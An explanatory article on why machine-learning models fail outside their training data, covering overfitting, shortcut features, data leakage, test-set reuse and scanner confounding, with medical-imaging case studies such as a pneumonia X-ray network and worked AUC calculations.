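# Overfitting and spurious features: why machine-learning models fail outside their training data in high-stakes settings

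## What it means for a model to generalise

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Given one new patient with pneumonia and one without, both chosen at random from those two systems, the network scored the one with pneumonia higher 93.1% of the time. For patients from a third system, in Indiana, it did so 81.5% of the time.

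Machine learning is a way of building programs from examples. In supervised learning, its most common form, each example pairs an input (an X-ray, a photograph of a bird) with a label (pneumonia, the species), and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels. The pneumonia network had almost seven million parameters. Developers already have the labels for the training examples, so a model is useful only on cases that nobody has labelled yet. A model generalises if it performs about as well on new cases as on its training examples. This definition doesn't specify which new cases, and much of the disagreement about why models fail outside their training data depends on which ones are meant.

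### Sample, population and the same-source assumption

Developers usually split their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters and the validation set, which Zech and colleagues call the tune set, to make choices about training, such as when to stop. They hold the test set out of both steps and use it to estimate performance on unseen cases. For the pneumonia network, the training, validation and test sets contained 70%, 10% and 20% of the patients in the two hospital systems.

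Some notation makes the logic easier to see. Write f for the model, x for an input, y for its label, and loss(f(x), y) for the cost of the model's answer, which in the simplest case is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Following Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine-learning textbook, the average error on a sample S of n examples is

R_S(f) = (1/n) × (loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ))

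and the expected error on the population P behind the sample is

R_P(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)], where (X, Y) is a random draw from P.

Standard training searches for the f that makes R_S(f) small on the training set. The textbook name for this is empirical risk minimisation. What a user cares about is R_P(f), and Hardt and Recht connect the two by an identity that they cheerfully call a tautology:

R_P(f) = R_S(f) + (R_P(f) − R_S(f)).

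The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training sample. A good model needs both a small gap and a small error on the sample. A model that answers "healthy" to every X-ray has a gap of about zero, but it is useless because it never detects disease.

Keeping the gap small, or even measuring it, requires an assumption beyond the algebra, namely that every example, old or new, is drawn independently from the same P (abbreviated i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed). If this holds, the average error of a fixed model over fresh cases approaches R_P(f) as the number of cases grows. Training cases are not fresh, because the procedure picked f for doing well on them, so the test set has to be kept separate.

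Hardt and Recht illustrate the assumption with a pollster who picks voters uniformly at random from everyone eligible to vote in the United States. Few real datasets are collected this way. A hospital's archive holds the patients who happened to go there, and populations change over time. Hardt and Recht acknowledge this difficulty but, as is common in learning theory, mostly set it aside.

Suppose, then, that the new cases come from a different population Q. The difference between P and Q is a distribution shift, and the increase over the training error splits into two parts:

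R_Q(f) − R_S(f) = (R_P(f) − R_S(f)) + (R_Q(f) − R_P(f)).

A test set from P, the familiar source, measures the first bracket but not the second. Shifts can also occur over time instead of between places. Anglin (2025), in *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning*, describes Google Flu Trends, which for a while used search terms to predict official American flu figures days before their release, but later greatly overestimated them. The cause is uncertain, but one hypothesis is that Google changed the data by changing its search platform, for instance by suggesting search terms to users.

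The second bracket can be negative. Zech and colleagues point out that a model whose internal data have noisy labels may score better on an external set with cleaner ones. The bracket can also be large simply because the external cases are harder, with blurrier images or milder disease. A drop in performance at a new site therefore does not by itself show what went wrong.

### Overfitting and spurious features

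Two different faults can cause the same poor result at a new site, and a hypothetical pneumonia detector can have both. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of X-rays from hospitals A and B. Technicians at both hospitals place a small metal marker in the corner of each image, round at A and square at B. Hospital A takes very ill patients, and 90% of its X-rays show pneumonia, compared with 10% at B.

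In the first version, the network memorises the exact pixel position of the marker in every training image, along with that image's label, so its training error is zero. On new X-rays from A and B, the marker positions match none of the stored ones and are unrelated to disease, so the network is wrong half the time. This is overfitting. The network has fitted accidental details of its training sample, and it performs worse even on new cases from the same source. Testing it on held-out data would reveal the problem.

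In the second version, the network learns to predict pneumonia when an image has a round marker and no pneumonia when it has a square one. It is wrong on 10% of the training images and 10% of new images from hospitals A and B, so the generalisation gap is zero. Testing on held-out images doesn't expose the problem, because the markers go with disease at the same rates in those images as in the training images. Hospital C uses square markers, and half its patients have pneumonia. The network predicts no pneumonia for every patient there, so its error is 50%.

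The marker's shape is a spurious feature. It plays no part in the disease, and its association with the label in the training data may not hold elsewhere. The hospital is the confounder, a variable that creates this association because it is linked to both the marker and the label. The network's use of the marker is called shortcut reliance.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the second fault with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind but fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved elsewhere. At least three rules fit the original pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Test pictures from the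 same source can't show which rule the network uses, no matter how many there are. The paper calls features that fail on same-source test data "overfitting features", and those that pass there but fail on data from a different source "shortcut features".

The hospital pneumonia network is an example of the second fault, at least according to its makers. They stopped training when performance on the tune set stopped improving, a standard guard against overfitting. The network did well on held-out patients from the two hospital systems it was trained on, but its performance still dropped in Indiana.

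### Constructs and irrelevant variance

The pictures do not determine which of the three rules for stars and moons is right. People classify by shape and expect a network to do the same, but Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Calling a feature irrelevant requires first saying what the model's output should measure.

Educational testing has a vocabulary for this, which owes much to the psychologist Samuel Messick. The construct is what a score should measure. In a mathematics exam full of long word problems, some of the variation in pupils' marks comes from how well they read, which is called construct-irrelevant variance. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the exam covers only a small part of mathematics. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies both terms to AI. It warns, for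 example, that an AI tool may raise people's test scores through superficial fluency or verbosity without improving the skill the test should measure.

A classifier is a measuring instrument too, and Anglin observes that it is two steps removed from the construct it measures, because people first turn the construct into labels and the model then learns to reproduce those labels. Either step can go wrong. At one of the two hospital systems that supplied data for the pneumonia network, software derived the labels from radiologists' written reports and counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A network trained on such labels can at best learn to predict what a report would mention.

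Anglin's example of the second step is a 2016 paper that claimed to infer criminality from photographs of faces. Critics noticed that the photographs of non-criminals came from personal and professional websites, where people tend to smile, and those of criminals from formal identification sources, where they mostly do not. The classifier had learned to detect smiles, a construct-irrelevant feature that would still have worked well on held-out photographs from the same sources.

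An irrelevant feature can still be stable across settings. Doctors treat a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) with a chest tube, which is much easier to see on an X-ray than the condition itself. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to find tubes. Because doctors elsewhere also use chest tubes, such a network might perform well at many hospitals but miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. A model can therefore perform well in other places (external validity) without its output measuring the right thing (construct validity).

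### Association, encoding and reliance

Discussions of spurious features often run three claims together:

1. The feature goes with the label in the training data.
2. The model's internal features encode it, in the sense that one could read it off them.
3. The model's predictions depend on it.

The third is the damaging one, and it does not follow from the other two, because a network could encode exactly which hospital each image came from without using that information in its predictions.

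In the pneumonia network's training data, diagnosis was strongly associated with hospital system: 34.2% of the X-rays from one system were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the other. Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to recognise hospitals, and it identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of images from these two systems. People usually cite this result as evidence that the pneumonia network used the association, but it shows only that the images contain information about their source. The well-known heatmaps that highlight a metal token in the corner also come from the hospital-recognition network. Geirhos and colleagues treat the two networks as one in their summary of the case.

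A further experiment provides evidence that the detector relied on the hospital. Zech and colleagues retrained it on samples that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospital systems. When both systems had equal pneumonia rates, the AUC (the ranking measure in the opening example) was 0.739 on familiar hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from one system, the AUC rose to 0.899 on familiar hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that dataset had only 39 positive X-rays. Still, the network's behaviour changed when the experimenters changed little besides the association between hospital and pneumonia, which is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital.

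*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) treats traces of a patient's sex, age or race in medical images as potential shortcuts that a model may learn to rely on if they correlate with the diagnosis in the training data.

A common name for the whole problem, the Clever Hans effect, comes from an early test of reliance. Hans was a horse in Germany whose owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked him sums, and he tapped out the answers with a hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen, including a vet, a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, correctly found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. People tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when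 they reached it, and Hans stopped on that cue. In every earlier show he could see a questioner who knew the answer, so more shows of that kind would not have revealed that he couldn't do arithmetic. Critics have noted that Pfungst never managed to make Hans give wrong answers by acting out the cues on purpose.

### Measures of accuracy

When a model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, its correct answers are true positives or true negatives, and its errors are false positives (false alarms) or false negatives (misses). The common performance measures are ratios of the counts of these four outcomes.

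- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of sick patients whom the model flags: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).
- Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears: true negatives / (true negatives + false positives).
- Precision is the share of flagged patients who really are sick: true positives / (true positives + false positives).
- Accuracy is the share of all patients whom it gets right.

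Most models output a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which a score counts as a positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. The AUC equals the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so a model that guesses at random scores 0.5 and one that ranks every positive above every negative scores 1.

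The hypothetical detector that relies on marker shape shows how much these can differ. A new hospital, D, uses square markers, as C does, and one in ten of its patients has pneumonia.

| Measure | A and B together | C (half ill) | D (one in ten ill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Specificity | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 90% | undefined, no alarms | undefined, no alarms |
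| Accuracy | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At D the accuracy is exactly what it was at home, and the detector misses every case of pneumonia.

Another reason to treat precision with care is that it depends on how common the disease is. With the threshold set to catch about 95% of cases, the real pneumonia network had a precision of 49.1% at the hospital where a third of the X-rays were positive. In Indiana, where 1% were positive, its precision was 1.3%, or about one true case in 77 alarms. Specificity also fell, from 45.1% to 23.0%, but even at the old specificity, precision in Indiana would have been only about 2%.

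The AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it loses detail about how a model performs at each one. Hardt and Recht draw two ROC curves with the same area. If false alarms must stay below 10% of healthy patients, one model can detect up to 80% of sick patients and the other only 50%.

### From internal test to field test

Tests of a finished model fall roughly into three levels. An internal test uses held-out cases from the same source as the training data. External validation uses data collected independently, usually at another site. Field testing tries the model in the setting, workflow and population where people will use it. Some studies fall between the first two levels. For example, Anglin describes a classifier of teachers' questions whose developers trained it on one set of schools and held back a whole school for validation.

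Each step up exposes assumptions that the step below shares with the training data. An internal test can detect that a model has memorised marker positions. Detecting reliance on marker shapes requires external validation at a site whose markers don't follow the same pattern. The chest-tube detector may pass both tests and fail only among untreated patients.

A result from one external site is weak evidence that a model generalises, or that it fails to. Zech and colleagues trained a network on data from a single hospital system, where its AUC was 0.750. The AUC was 0.695 at a second system and 0.725 in Indiana, but they could not distinguish the Indiana drop from chance. A team that had tested the model only in Indiana would have reported that it generalised. Many teams do not test at any external site. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical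 Image Analysis*, could confirm independent external validation in 173 (24.5%) of 705 studies that adapted foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data) to medical images.

### What makes a setting high-stakes

A statistical fault that is a nuisance in a photo album can be dangerous in a clinic. A setting is high-stakes when errors are harmful, hard to see and repeated at scale. The harm might be a missed pneumonia or, in Hardt and Recht's examples, a lost college place or social benefit.

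Errors are hard to see because people use models on cases that don't have labels yet. If the detector wrongly clears a patient, the patient goes home and no one records the mistake that day. The internal test result stays on record, and Zech and colleagues worry that clinicians who trust it may believe the system is more accurate than it is.

A model's mistake can do more harm than a radiologist's because it can be repeated at every hospital that uses the model. A detector that relies on marker shape makes the same mistake on every sick patient at hospital D, and at every other hospital with square markers that installs it. Radiologists also make mistakes, but one may not share another's bad habits, and a second reader has some chance of catching them. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) points out that shortcuts often involve sensitive attributes,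 in which case the repeated mistake falls on a particular group of people.

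## Overfitting, leakage and reused test sets as the explanation

When a model performs worse than expected at a new hospital, the simplest explanation is that its developers overestimated it from the start, because they had too few cases or because their test set was not really separate from their training set. If so, most of the shortfall is R_P(f) − R_S(f), the gap on the familiar source, which a badly built test hid. The remedy would be simple, and would consist of splitting the data properly, using each test set sparingly and collecting larger samples.

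Research on predicting civil wars best supports this view. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, checked 12 papers in that field with complete code and data available. Four reported that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Those four were also the only ones in which Kapoor and Narayanan found errors. Correcting the errors was enough to eliminate the advantage in three of the papers and reduce it from 0.14 to 0.01 of AUC in the fourth, without testing the models on a new country or decade.

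### Memorising random labels

Modern neural networks are large enough to memorize their training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They replaced the label of every training image with a random one, so nothing in the pictures could predict the labels. Then they trained a small version of the image network Inception, with 1.6 million parameters, without changing the training settings. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Networks also fitted the training set perfectly when the pictures were random noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the full-size Inception learned 95.2% of about a million random labels.

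With the correct labels, the small network also reached 100% on the training images, but it scored 85.75% on the test images. Training accuracy was the same for a network that could recognise frogs and one that had learned nothing useful. Zhang and colleagues used this to challenge the learning theory of the time, which tried to guarantee a small generalisation gap by limiting how many different labellings a model could fit. Such a theory offers no guarantee for a network that can fit any labelling. The usual restraints on training didn't explain the test accuracy either, because the network did well without them. Training on randomly cropped images raised test accuracy to about 89%, and penalising large parameters made almost no difference.

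A model can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new cases. Many parameter settings fit the same training set without error but give different predictions on other inputs, so performance on new cases depends on which setting the training procedure finds. Suppose a linear model predicts with a weighted sum of 1,000 features and has 100 training examples. Infinitely many sets of weights get every example exactly right. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, corrects the weights in small steps, each of which adds a multiple of a training input to them. If the weights start at zero, they can only end up as a combination of the training inputs, and the one exact fit of that form is the fit with the smallest weights overall. Small weights keep the predictions for similar inputs close together. The fit therefore carries over to new cases if similar inputs usually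 share a label, but not if the labels are random.

Zhang and colleagues offered this only as a partial explanation, since deep networks are not linear. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found no satisfactory account of why deep networks generalise. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) supplied a clue by repeating the random-label experiment with data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). Most layers of the network then learned features useful for real tasks, and only the last layers stored the random labels.

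A perfect training score does not show whether a network has overfitted. Checking for overfitting requires cases the network has not memorized. A network that can memorize arbitrary labels for CIFAR-10 images can certainly memorize a few hundred patients, and if some of those patients also appear in the test set, the test partly measures memorization.

### The best of a hundred models

A test set can mislead even if no training case has slipped into it. Suppose a team trains 100 models that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tries them all on the same 1,000 test cases. Chance scatters the scores around 80% with a standard error of

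√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126,

or about 1.3 percentage points. If the models make their errors independently, the best of the 100 scores lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the winner scores about 83%. The team reports 83%, and on new patients the model gets 80%. It looks like a failure to generalise, although the patients are the same kind as before and the model is exactly as good as it always was.

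The winner's bonus grows slowly with the number of models. With 1,000 test cases, it is about 2 points for ten models and 5 for ten thousand. A larger test set solves this particular problem. With 10,000 cases, the best of 100 models would gain only about 1 point.

Trying models one after another can do more harm, because each result guides the next attempt. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) pointed to Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction competitions. Entrants could submit many models and see their scores on a public leaderboard, while the organisers kept a second test set for the end. According to the paper, comparing the two scores frequently revealed significant overfitting to the leaderboard's test set.

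The size of the bonus in the example depends heavily on the assumption that the models' errors are independent. Real models tend to get the same hard cases wrong. If every pair of the 100 scores had a correlation of 0.75, the bonus would halve to about 1.6 points, and if all the models made identical predictions, it would be zero. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes this similarity as a reason why heavily reused test sets have remained more reliable than the theory would suggest.

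### Leakage

Leakage is information in training or testing that would not be available in real use and that inflates the measured performance. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types. Some researchers have no separate test set, leave duplicates on both sides of the split, or use the whole dataset to select features or fill in missing values (one of the civil war papers made this last mistake). Others give the model a feature it should not have, such as prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. They also count it as leakage when the test cases don't represent the cases the claim is about. A common example is a claim about new patients that rests on a test with old ones.

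Kapoor and Narayanan's survey found 22 papers, from 17 fields, that together identified leakage in 294 studies. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. One review on the list found pitfalls in 156 of 171 studies that predicted legal decisions, and another found them in 39 of 50 radiology studies. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that they suspect the total is a vast underestimate. They may be right, but we can't tell from the list how common leakage is, because it includes only papers that found problems.

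Medical images are especially prone to leakage because one patient usually supplies many of them. *MalariaNet* describes a public collection of 27,558 blood-cell images from only about 200 patient slides. Researchers usually split it by cell, which can put cells from one patient in both the training and test sets, although every filename includes the slide number. The review *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* describes an experiment on one set of brain scans. Accuracy was 94% when the slices that make up each scan were split at random, and 66% when all slices from one person were kept on the same side of the split. Only 2 of the 44 studies in the review met all three of its criteria for credible reporting. For tissue images, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites inflation of up to 41 percentage points when images from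 one patient are split between training and test sets.

Leakage affects some models much more than others, even within one disease. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) re-examined models for Parkinson's disease. Splitting the data by recording instead of by person had inflated the AUC of voice-based detection by 0.11 to 0.20. Splitting by person still gave an AUC of roughly 0.69 to 0.78, so the voice recordings do carry some information about the disease. A second model, which estimated disease severity from repeated home measurements, had mostly learned to recognize individual patients. For new patients, it was no better than predicting the average severity every time.

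Practice also appears to have improved. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage. But the reviewers had to rely on what the studies reported about their own splits, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that nobody could have caught the civil war errors by reading the papers. The improvement has not reached every field either. In *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental X-ray models, only 4 of 16 publications confirmed that they had split their data by patient.

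### Bacteria from the same plate

Two images can also be linked by something other than a shared patient. In *Machine learning identification of Pseudomonas aeruginosa strains from colony image data*, Rattray, Lowhorn and colleagues (2023) trained a network to distinguish 69 strains of a bacterium that often causes hospital infections. They grew four colonies of each strain, kept 266 usable photographs and used a tenth of the data for validation. The network identified the strain correctly in 92.9% of the validation images.

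Rattray and colleagues did not trust this figure. The validation images came from the same agar plate and overnight culture as the training images and were taken on the same day, so the network might have been responding to the lighting. A different experimenter therefore grew fresh cultures and photographed one new colony of each strain on another day. The network scored 90.7% on these 69 images. The two-point difference amounts to one or two colonies in a test of this size, so the final network had apparently learned something about the bacteria.

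The worry was still justified, because when the team left random brightness changes out of the training procedure, the network scored 78.3% on the validation images and 52.2% on the new ones. Leaving out any other step produced a gap of at most about 5 points. Without the brightness changes, the network probably relied on lighting that was constant within one session and different in the next. Validation images from the first session would have revealed little of this.

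Their validation set had another weakness. According to the paper's methods section, they split the images after making the altered copies, so versions of one photograph could have ended up in both the training and validation sets. The separate test set avoids this problem but has two limitations of its own. The second experimenter followed the same protocol as the first, and the team compared four network designs on the new images as well as the validation images, so even the 90.7% may be slightly inflated by selection of the best design.

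### A new test set for ImageNet

If reusing test sets were the main reason that models perform worse than expected, the effect should be visible on ImageNet, where researchers had spent almost a decade tuning models against the same 50,000 images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to select the ones that showed the right object. They ran a wide range of published models on 10,000 of the new images, and also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set, with 2,000 images.

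Every model was less accurate on the new images, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

A drop like this can come from chance, from reuse of the old test set, or from a difference between the old and new images. Chance accounts for about one point in a test of 10,000 images. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. Later models had gone through more rounds of tuning against the old test set. If the tuning had merely fitted that set, these models would lose the most accuracy on new images, but they tended to lose less. AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, lost 12.5 points, against 10.7 for the best model. Across all the models, each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.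 The ranking of the models hardly changed.

The arithmetic for the hundred models supports the same conclusion. At 80% accuracy on 50,000 images, the standard error is under 0.2 percentage points, and even the luckiest of a million equally good, independent models would score less than one point above its true accuracy. Someone who adapts each attempt to the last result can gain more. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) warns that relatively few such attempts could in principle cause substantial overfitting, but adds that something seems to prevent this worst case in practice.

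Recht and colleagues suspected that the choice of images explained the drop in accuracy. They had recorded how many workers selected each picture, and they built three versions of the test set with different average selection rates, all from correctly labelled Flickr photographs. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version with an average rate of 73%, close to the 71% they measured for the original images. It fell by 3.2 points at 85% and rose by 2.1 at 93%.

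*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) later found a flaw in how the new test set was matched to the original. A handful of workers gives only a noisy estimate of how recognisable a picture is, so some pictures reach a selection rate of 70% by luck. This happens more often in a raw pool with many doubtful candidates than in a collection that has already been filtered. The new set was therefore harder than its selection rates suggested. The same selection effect inflates the score of the best model chosen from many on one test set. Because the harder pictures account for part of the drop in accuracy, the drop is less alarming as a sign of fragile models, and even less of it is left for test reuse to explain.

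Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount and left the ranking intact. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the inflation from tuning directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models in groups of 30 with different training settings, then picked the best of each group once with a validation set and once with the test set. Picking with the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a language task with only about 4,000 examples. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, the two methods gave the same score, almost always because they had chosen the same model. The experiment covers a single search through random settings, so it can't rule out a larger effect from years of tuning by many groups. The early suspicion about Kaggle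 has also weakened. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a later study of about a hundred competitions with fresh test sets, which found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Test reuse is a poor explanation for large drops in performance on large benchmarks. It is more plausible for small test sets, and many clinical and scientific test sets are small. In one of the civil war studies that Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined, the test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. The reported AUC was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95, which is wide enough that a model could easily score best by chance.

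### What a clean random split cannot reveal

Leakage is a better candidate than test reuse, because it can account for drops of 20 or 30 points. But removing it doesn't always change the score, and an unchanged score doesn't show that the test was sound. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, audited the public brain-scan collections that researchers most often use to train tumour classifiers. In the most popular one, 28.8% of the test images had a near-identical twin in the training set. Vangala and colleagues removed those images from the test and rescored nine kinds of network. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, changed by less than one point on average. (*Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* reports that such twins do raise scores, so this result may not hold for every collection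 and network.)

Removing duplicate images isn't enough to show that the networks learned to recognise tumours, because it does little to reduce the overlap in patients between the training and test sets. Of the test images that Vangala and colleagues could trace to a patient, 95.5% came from someone who was also in the training set. The collection also combines several sources with different mixes of diagnoses. A simple model that saw only properties of the image files, such as their dimensions and size in bytes, separated scans with and without tumours at a balanced accuracy of 0.959, about as well as some of the trained networks. This result shows that the source of an image is almost enough to identify the diagnosis, and a random split preserves this association in the test set. It doesn't establish what the networks relied on, because they never received the file properties.

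Splitting the data by patient prevents a model from scoring well by recognising patients, but the model can still recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues split their data by patient, and their pneumonia network still did worse in Indiana. A larger sample from the same hospitals would have measured the network's performance there more precisely, but would not have revealed the drop in Indiana.

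Kapoor and Narayanan also classify the pneumonia study as leakage, because its test set has sampling bias. This is consistent, because a test on familiar hospitals doesn't support a claim about others. But if leakage covers this case, clean random splits are no longer enough to prevent it, and the leakage explanation loses the simple remedy that made it attractive. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends holding out whole hospitals or devices when the claim concerns new ones, which already goes beyond random splitting and is closer to collecting independent data.

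Research on diagnosing autism from brain scans shows how much overfitting, leakage and reused test sets can explain. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* notes that the main public dataset has fewer than 900 usable participants, although finding reliable associations between brain and behaviour takes thousands. Some studies that add questionnaire data report accuracies of 95% to 100%. In a challenge where entrants had no access to the final test cases, the best submissions reached an AUC of about 0.80, which fell to 0.72 on data the organisers later added from an outside site.

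## Confounded data as the explanation, with scanners and hospitals as the case

One view blames failures at new sites entirely on confounded data. For example, a hospital with many sick patients may use one scanner while a hospital with few uses another. A network trained on X-rays from both reduces its average error by recognising the scanner. On this view, the network has solved the problem its developers set, and their mistake was to collect data in which the scanner predicts disease. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) likewise traces spurious features in medical images to the way people acquire them.

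### Two hospitals with different scanners

Suppose hospitals A and B supply equal numbers of X-rays, and the disease affects 30% of patients at A and 5% at B. Each hospital uses a different make of scanner, and a network can recognise the make from the image. At both hospitals, a real sign of the disease, such as a shadow on the lung, appears in the X-rays of 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones.

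A model that uses only the sign ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one if the sick patient has the sign and the healthy one lacks it, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two patients tie if both have the sign or both lack it, which happens with probability 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. The AUC counts a tie as half, so it is 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80, at each hospital and in the pooled data.

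A model that also recognises the scanner can do better. For a patient at A who has the sign, Bayes' rule gives

P(disease | sign, A) = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%.

The same calculation for the other three groups gives this table.

| Group | Probability of disease | Share of all sick patients | Share of all healthy patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sign | 63% | 68.6% | 8.5% |
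| B, sign | 17% | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| A, no sign | 10% | 17.1% | 33.9% |
| B, no sign | 1% | 2.9% | 46.1% |

The best possible predictor ranks patients in this order. To get its AUC, multiply each group's share of the sick by the share of healthy patients in lower groups plus half the share in the same group, and add up the results:

0.686 × 0.957 + 0.114 × 0.858 + 0.171 × 0.630 + 0.029 × 0.230 ≈ 0.87.

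Using the scanner has raised the AUC by 0.07, and the gain is genuine as long as the patients come from A and B in the same proportions. At a new hospital where every patient goes through the same scanner, the scanner can't separate anyone from anyone else. The model ranks by the sign alone, and its AUC is 0.80. Now suppose the link is reversed, so that 5% of patients scanned with A's make are sick and 30% of those scanned with B's. The model still ranks the groups in the old order, but most of the sick now belong to the second group:

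0.114 × 0.942 + 0.686 × 0.842 + 0.029 × 0.570 + 0.171 × 0.170 ≈ 0.73.

This is worse than ignoring the scanner. The AUC also understates the harm in a clinic that acts on a threshold. If doctors follow up every patient with a predicted risk above 20%, only patients who were scanned on A's scanner and have the sign qualify. This rule catches 69% of cases in the pooled data and 11% after the reversal. At a hospital that has only B's make of scanner, it catches none, even though the AUC there is still 0.80.

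Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, treat the general case. They define a correlation shift as a change in how often a spurious feature accompanies each label, while the labels stay equally common and images with a given label and feature look the same as before. The reversal above meets this definition. They prove that a model can be the best possible one for the training population P, and almost perfect there, and still fail after such a shift. They also bound the damage. In the notation used earlier, for any shifted population Q,

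|R_S(f) − R_Q(f)| ≤ |R_S(f) − R_P(f)| + CSV(f).

The first term on the right is the ordinary generalisation gap. CSV, or conditional spurious variation, is the largest difference in the model's average loss between scanners among patients with the same diagnosis, averaged over the diagnoses. The model that uses only the sign makes errors equally often on both scanners, so its CSV is zero and no correlation shift can worsen its performance. Adding patients from A and B shrinks the first term but does not change the CSV.

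### How scanners and workflows mark images

A digital X-ray detector turns the rays that pass through the body into a grid of numbers. Detectors differ in pixel size, noise and how their output rises with exposure, and each manufacturer's software adjusts contrast and sharpens edges in its own way. CT scanners compute cross-sections from X-rays taken at many angles, using a filter called a reconstruction kernel that trades sharpness against noise. In MRI, the magnet's strength, the receiving coils and the pulse timing all affect the image. *The Protocol Genome A Self Supervised Learning Framework from DICOM Headers* (2025) lists coils, kernels and radiation dose adjustments among the settings that vary when researchers pool scans, and notes that some of them correlate with the labels. Hospitals then compress and store the files, which can leave further traces in the images.

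The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient are the most visible clue to an X-ray's hospital, but not the only one. Zech and colleagues divided X-rays from one hospital system into 49 regions, and their hospital-recognition network could identify the source with at least 95% certainty from about 36 of them on average. Cropping out the corners would therefore not hide the hospital. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such traces "fingerprints" of acquisition and processing.

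Scanner fingerprints can mislead a model because patients don't reach scanners at random. Doctors order portable X-rays for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the source of most of the pneumonia cases in the study by Zech and colleagues, about 80% of the X-rays with a record of the equipment came from portable units, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

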